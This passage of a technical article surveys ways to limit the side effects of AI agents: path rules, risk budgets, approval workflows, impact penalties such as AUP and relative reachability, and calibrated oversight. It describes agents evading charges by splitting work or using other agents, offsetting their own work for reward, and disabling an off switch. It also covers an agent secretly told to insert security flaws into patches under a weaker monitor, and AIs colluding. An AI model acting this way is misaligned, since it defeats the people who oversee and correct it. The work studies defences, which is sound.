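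Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that such rules should apply to an agent's whole path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Their policy function takes the agent's identity, its path, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability that the action would violate a rule. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak confidential data. Access permissions that ignore earlier steps cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. If the check has held back an action that would affect the supplier, a path rule for the retailer might require approval for any later action that would also affect the supplier. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

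*Bounded Agents* includes simple path rules, which list action types that may not occur together in a session. In a benchmark with 544 attempts to steal data, the complete list blocked every attempt. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. A list of forbidden combinations, like a dependency graph, gives little protection against anything it omits.

Another kind of path rule adds up risk. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging each action for the risk it adds to a running total. If *E* is the exposure so far, *e* is the exposure that the next action adds, and *Φ* converts exposure into a price, the charge is

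*Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)*

An agent can't reduce this charge by splitting an action into smaller ones, as long as one running total covers them all. Suppose exposure is the number of affected systems and *Φ(E)* is *E*². One action that affects four systems is charged 16. Four actions that affect one system each are charged 1, 3, 5 and 7, which also adds up to 16. If each charge were calculated from zero exposure, the four would add up to only 4. An agent can therefore still avoid the charge by opening a new session or acting through another agent, unless the running total includes those actions.

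Depth doesn't add up in this way. Ten separate actions of depth 2 still have a maximum depth of 2, however much harm they do together, so a company that wants to limit a whole session needs a budget for some other quantity.

### A budget that increased harm

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a budget in a simulation and found that it made matters worse. In each of 20 runs, simulated agents took 120,000 actions in sequences of 20. Of these, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The control software received noisy estimates of *p*, the probability that an action was wrong, and *c*, the harm it would do if wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1.

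For each action, the software could run it directly, verify it first, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. It chose the option with the lowest value of

*γpc + cost*

where *γ* is the share of errors that remain after the intervention and the cost covers computing and people's time. The researchers set *γ* to 1 for running the action directly, 0.42 for verification, 0.15 for a sandbox and 0.04 for human approval. Sandboxes were available only for reversible actions, and human approval only for irreversible ones with a high estimated harm.

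A second version also kept a running total of *pc* for the actions it ran directly. If an action would push the total above a budget of 0.08, this version had to choose an intervention instead. The researchers adjusted both versions to use the same amount of computing. At least one seriously harmful error occurred in 7.02% of sequences without the budget and 11.82% with it.

The budget tended to run out late in a sequence, and the software then used computing on low-risk actions. Because total computing was held equal, this left less for the dangerous ones. The budget reduced requests for human approval from 8.7% of actions to 4.3%, but the original version could have matched that rate with about the same harm.

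The total also did not reliably bound expected harm. It does so only if each estimate of *pc* is at least as high as the true value, and the estimate was too low for 54% of the actions that the second version ran directly. Chen's proposal therefore requires cautious upper estimates, although these would use up the budget even sooner.

The simulation doesn't test a depth limit or lists of forbidden combinations, because it has no dependent systems and the researchers assumed the effectiveness of each intervention instead of measuring it. But it is evidence against any cumulative budget that treats early and late actions alike, including the one in *Bounded Agents*. With a budget of 1, an agent that edits two shared documents at 0.40 each has 0.20 left, which is too little for a third edit, even a routine one.

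### What happens at the limit

The simplest response is to refuse the action. Before anything has run, a refusal only delays or prevents the work. In the middle of a cascade, it may leave some systems updated and others not, and the earlier steps may no longer be reversible. For example, if the counter stopped a price correction after it reached the website but before it reached billing, customers would see the new price but billing would still charge them the old one.

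Blocking a request can also cause further activity, because many programs retry failed requests. When Lambda blocks a message from a queue, the queue keeps resending the message up to its own retry limit, then moves it to a "dead-letter" queue if the customer has set one up. AWS warns customers not to let the dead-letter queue invoke the same function, since this could start another loop.

The company can instead defer the action until a condition is met, for example until programmers have updated billing. The check should then run again, because the dependencies may have changed during the wait.

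If the software asks a person for approval, the approval should cover only the action that the person saw. In Muruaga's system, an approval is valid for one use, expires after a set time, and applies only to the exact action, target and settings in the request. An agent with approval to rename `qty` couldn't use that approval to rename another column.

The fourth response is to substitute a safer action that serves the same purpose. Chen's examples include saving a draft instead of sending an email, preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and logging a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table. In Chen's framework, the contract fixes each substitute in advance. Otherwise, an operator who is charged for the difference in risk between an action and its substitute could lower the charge by choosing a risky substitute.

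For the rename, the agent could instead add a `quantity` column and keep `qty`, so existing programs would continue to work. The restocking agent could save the cancellation as a draft. Either substitute lets the agent continue with the rest of its task. But a draft is safe only while no other system acts on it. If a scheduled job sends all drafts at midnight, saving one only delays the cascade.

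### The load on reviewers

Harmful cascades are usually rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 would set off a harmful cascade. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly holds back 5% of the harmless ones sends 585 actions to reviewers, 495 of them harmless. At two minutes each, the 585 reviews take almost 20 hours a day.

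The simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how the choice of rule affects this load. Using the same amount of computation, they compared their method with two simpler ones. One ranked actions by *pc* and the other by *c* alone, and both gave the top-ranked actions the strongest available intervention.

| Method | Sequences with serious harm | Actions sent to a person | Requests per 10,000 actions |
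|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 7.02% | 8.7% | 870 |
| Ranking by *pc* | 5.82% | 12.6% | 1,260 |
| Ranking by *c* | 4.38% | 13.8% | 1,380 |

More approvals went with less serious harm, partly because the researchers assumed that a reviewer removes 96% of errors regardless of workload. Approval fatigue would therefore reduce the advantage of the two methods that send people the most requests. Kaptein and colleagues add that a violation may happen before the request arrives, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions.

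Strict rules also stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often an agent completed its user's task across 949 pairs of a task and an attack. Denying every action that needed approval lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points compared with no protection. When a simulated person granted those approvals, the rate still fell by 8.6 points, because other rules blocked some useful actions outright.

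To reduce the load, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility, as Huang and Zhou's approval gate does. It adds a middle tier of medium-risk actions that run while an operator receives a notice. Automatic filters remove clear violations first, so reviewers see mainly the ambiguous cases. Each request includes the agent's reasoning, its earlier steps and an assessment of the likely impact. A predicted cascade would be useful in that assessment.

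Notices suit the middle tier only if they arrive quickly. Lambda's email about a blocked loop can take up to 3.5 hours, by which time the retailer's supplier might have given the delivery slot away. For actions that wait for review, AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system uses a safe default, such as a saved draft. If the request went through automatically instead, the depth limit would stop working whenever reviewers fell behind.

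## Limiting side effects by size instead of depth

Before companies gave language-model agents access to their databases, AI safety researchers were looking for ways to limit an agent's side effects without counting steps. Their methods compare the world after an action with how it would have been otherwise, and penalise the agent for the difference. Under such a rule, a package that runs on 15 outside systems can incur a larger penalty than one that runs on a single system, although both have a depth of 1.

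### Everything has some impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with the problem that a powerful AI could pursue a modest goal destructively. An AI told to filter spam, for example, could do so by shutting down the internet. Nobody can list every such outcome in advance, so they proposed adding one general penalty to any goal:

*U = u − μR*

Here *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. *u* has an upper bound but *R* does not, so success can't outweigh unlimited impact.

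To measure *R*, Armstrong and Levinstein compare a world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it never was. Taken literally, this comparison always yields countless differences, because every action moves particles around and the changes spread. Some are large. In one example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter picks Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of small things could have swung the result.

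A measure therefore has to specify which differences matter. One of their suggestions is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to compare forecasts of them. If *V* is a possible list of values, *X* means that the AI is on and *¬X* means that it is off, the penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any list:

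*R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |*

The retailer could include in its list whether invoices go out tomorrow. If that were the only quantity, and the rename raised the chance of no invoices going out from 1% to 90%, *R* would be 0.89. The formula doesn't include dependencies, but the retailer would still have to forecast whether the invoices go out. Harm that leaves every listed quantity unchanged wouldn't increase *R*, so the list has to be long.

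Choosing *μ* is also difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small reduction might take the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. For some tasks there may be no safe value, because even the news that the AI had done something could have wide effects. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) still found theoretical and practical problems in defining and implementing low impact.

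### A box in a corner

Later researchers made the measure more precise by comparing what an agent could still do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), using a small grid where a box blocks a robot's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it.

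Penalising the robot for making the starting position unreachable gives both routes the same maximum penalty. The robot can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position after either route.

*Relative reachability* compares every possible state instead:

*d_RR = (1/N) Σ max( R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0 )*

The sum covers all *N* states *s*. *R(b, s)* and *R(c, s)* measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could reach *s* from the baseline state *b* and from the current state *c*. The result is the average loss of reachability. Suppose the grid has ten arrangements of robot and box, all reachable at the start. If nine remain reachable after the push to the right and three after the push into the corner, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.7.

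*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues write its measure as

*d_AU = (1/N) Σ | V_r(b) − V_r(c) |*

Each of the *N* goals is a reward function *r*, a rule that scores outcomes, and *V_r* is the best score the agent could get under that rule from a given state. The table works through the box example with three invented goals.

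| Goal | Box not moved | Box pushed right | Box pushed into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the box in the middle of the room | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Take the box to the next room | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Store the box in the corner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Average change** | | **0.13** | **0.53** |

The push into the corner makes the third goal easier, and AUP counts that change too. Turner and his co-authors chose to count gains because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. However, counting gains can also discourage useful changes.

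The agent then maximises its task reward minus *β* times the penalty. In the box test, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. Suppose the safe route takes two extra moves and the agent is penalised once on the other route. With relative reachability, the safe route is better when 0.6*β* exceeds 2, so *β* must be above about 3.3. If *β* were 500, even the penalty for the push to the right would equal the reward for reaching the goal. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A company has no such measure for side effects it hasn't thought of, so the published scores show what the penalties can do when *β* is well chosen.

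The goals in AUP don't have to resemble what the designers care about. In a similar test with a crate, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid the corner. Turner and his co-authors take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

### Choosing the baseline

Both formulas need a baseline state *b*, and a poor choice can reward strange behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eaten sushi counts as a loss relative to the starting state, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent at the retailer might block new customer orders because each order changes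 the orders table.

The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which an agent collects its reward and then cancels its own work. In a test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a side effect for as long as it stayed intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. An agent that repaired billing could have the same incentive to break it again.

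Turner and his co-authors proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives the penalty for an action once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by cancelling the action later. Both measures performed well with this baseline in the sushi, vase and box tests.

However, doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road who will crash by doing nothing. The penalty doesn't discourage the driver from spilling coffee in the car, because the spill adds no harm compared with a crash. Doing nothing can also be dangerous when an agent is halfway through moving a database.

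### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the coding agent renames the column at 3 PM, a comparison one minute later finds no missing sales, because the reporting job has not run yet. By the next morning, the zero in the sales report is part of the baseline, because it would appear even if the agent did nothing from then on.

*Conservative Agency* shows how large the error can be. In one test, an agent is shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison finds almost no difference between waiting and acting. The penalty for disabling the switch is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − *γ*), where the discount factor *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This equals 250 with the paper's value of 0.996.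 The version of AUP that made only the one-step comparison failed this test.

The remedy is a *rollout*, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. The software runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state without it, then compares them. Turner and his co-authors compared the two at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all later steps *k*:

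*(1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k)*

Here *V(s_k)* is the value of the simulated state after *k* steps. An effect that begins after *k* steps and then persists contributes *γ^k* of the full penalty. With *γ* at 0.99 and one step per hour, a failure that begins after 12 hours counts for 89%, and one that begins after 30 days counts for less than 0.1%. The discount gradually reduces the weight of later effects, whereas a depth limit excludes all effects beyond a fixed number of causal steps. Rollouts also need a forward model, so the forecasting errors that weaken a depth check affect them too.

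Even with accurate rollouts, an agent can lose its incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, and the agent is penalized immediately. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Similarly, an agent that had already been penalized for the rename would have no reason to add an alias that kept `qty` working.

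The 2020 paper therefore recommends a baseline that runs from the start of the task. It proves that, in an environment without randomness, its method then gives the agent no incentive to interfere with events it didn't cause. But this is the inaction baseline, which produced offsetting in the 2018 tests. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel an effect of the agent's own action. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, and neither baseline distinguishes between the two.

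### The SafeLife experiments

These tests used tiny worlds. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. They built a harder world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, and damage to them counts as a side effect.

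Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different states. It spent the rest of its training on the real task, with a penalty for changing that ability.

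For each task, the researchers generally used four sets of eight random levels and repeated the training five times per set. They scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of a level with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
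|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Agents with a much simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task, where cells appeared at random, agents with the simpler penalty usually earned nothing. AUP had its clearest advantage on this task, which is also the most like a company's live systems because they change all the time without the agent.

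The researchers tested the agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when there were more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, contrary to the earlier tests, and the researchers could not fully explain why. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also note that an agent may have distant effects that don't change its own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. This is a serious gap for cascades, because the retailer's lost delivery may not affect what the coding agent can do next.

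### Setting the penalty from observed violations

None of these papers offers a way to choose the penalty's weight so that it meets a stated safety target. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, also replaces AUP's goals with "overseers", which can be any programs or models that score an action. The agent proposes several actions, one of which must be a safe baseline *a₀*, such as deferring. The penalty for an action *a* is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline:

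*Δ(a) = Σ | q_i(a) − q_i(a₀) |*

The software picks the action with the highest *U(a) − λΔ(a)*, where *U* is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness. It then observes a loss *ℓ* between 0 (no violation) and 1, and updates the weight:

*λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)*

Here *α* is the target violation rate and *η* is the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, a violation raises *λ* by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in 20.

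Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most

*α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n*

where *λ₀* is the initial weight and *λ̄* is a weight high enough to make the software always choose the baseline. If *λ̄* − *λ₀* is 3, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires several things:

- The baseline action never causes a loss.
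- At least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline.
- The software observes each loss accurately and immediately.

If the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, *λ̄* becomes very large and the bound is too loose to be useful until *n* is large too. If losses are observed after a delay of at most a fixed *D* actions, the bound grows by *D/n*. The retailer might never connect a lost delivery with the rename, and the proof doesn't cover losses that nobody reports.

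The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, the quickest of which was the baseline. With a probability of one half, the agent received a secret instruction to insert a security flaw into the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each patch alongside four random files from the project and scored it using ten calls.

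| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. If the software had ignored them, chosen the most thorough patch for a random 9% of the issues and used the baseline for the rest, it would also have chosen flawed patches 5% of the time. It would have solved about 13.5% of the issues instead of 14.3%, a difference of about two issues out of 300. The same calculation gives the method an advantage of one to four issues at the other targets. Most of the safety in this test therefore came from using the baseline often enough.

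The adjustment was more valuable when conditions changed. In one test with a target of 5%, the probability of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80%, and the method's rate during that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a simulated landscape where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal violation rates, their method earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. In sample runs, their method did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), because the loss counted steps that harmed any animal, not the number of animals harmed.

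Controlling the rate of violations can still permit a lot of damage. If the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, a 5% target allows 500 violations a day. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Depth and size compared

| | Depth limit | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What it must know | Which systems depend on which, and which of them an action will affect | What will change, compared with a chosen baseline, and how much each change matters |
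| What it misses | Severe or widespread harm close to the action, and hidden channels | Harm outside the chosen quantities, goals or overseers' scores |
| How a person can audit it | Check the list of affected systems and count the steps | Check the largest contributions to the total, if the software records them |
| How an agent could satisfy it and still do harm | Change a system closer to the target | Earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or act through other agents |

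A depth limit is easier to audit than a size limit. A programmer who sees "report, restocking agent, supplier" can dispute any link in the chain, but an average change of 0.53 across random goals gives them no such links to check. Using named overseers instead of random goals makes a size limit easier to audit, because a reviewer can read each overseer's score.

The last row reflects that a depth limit is a fixed rule, whereas a useful enough action can outweigh a size penalty. However, splitting up an action is a less effective way to avoid a size penalty than a depth limit. If nothing else is changing, ten small steps that together reduce an ability by 0.5 incur at least as much total AUP penalty as one large step, because the absolute changes add up.

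That protection weakens when several agents share the work. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They also describe a deliberate version, in which two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Either coordinate is useless alone, so each AI has a low impact if the other is off, but together they deflect the asteroid. Similarly, two agents could each take down one of two copies of a database. An agent might also start a second agent and leave the harmful work to it. Armstrong examined this problem in later work on subagents, which *Low impact agency* cites.

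### Using both

None of these papers tests a size penalty together with a depth limit, so this design is an inference. The software would first remove every proposed action whose predicted depth exceeds the limit, then apply the calibrated penalty to the rest. Overman and Bayati's proof should still hold, because it applies to any finite list of actions that includes the baseline.

Suppose an agent has four ways to tidy the orders database, with these invented values and a depth limit of 2.

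| Action | Predicted depth | *U* | *Δ* | Score when *λ* = 1 | Score when *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the column | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Delete the archive of old orders | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −1.6 | 0.65 |
| Add a `quantity` column and keep `qty` | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Defer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the depth limit, the software would delete the archive, the most useful action within two steps. With only the size penalty, it would add the new column while *λ* is 1. But *λ* might fall to 0.1 after a long run of safe actions, and the software would then choose the rename. The combined rule adds the new column at both values of *λ*.

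The company could instead treat predicted depth as another overseer's score. A very useful action could then exceed the limit, and the penalty for each step would rise after violations and fall after safe actions. This may suit effects that the company can reverse, but a fixed limit is safer for effects that reach the supplier.

Removing deep actions might also improve the calibration. Deep effects can appear hours after the action that caused them, as in the AWS outage. Losses that appear sooner are easier to trace to an action and reduce the delay term in the bound.

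Both tests can still fail if nobody knows that the restocking agent reads the report. The deepest effect in the dependency graph is then on invoicing, at depth 2, so the rename passes the limit, and the overseers have no reason to penalise it for a lost delivery. A size penalty helps most when the company can foresee a harm that is only a step or two from the action.
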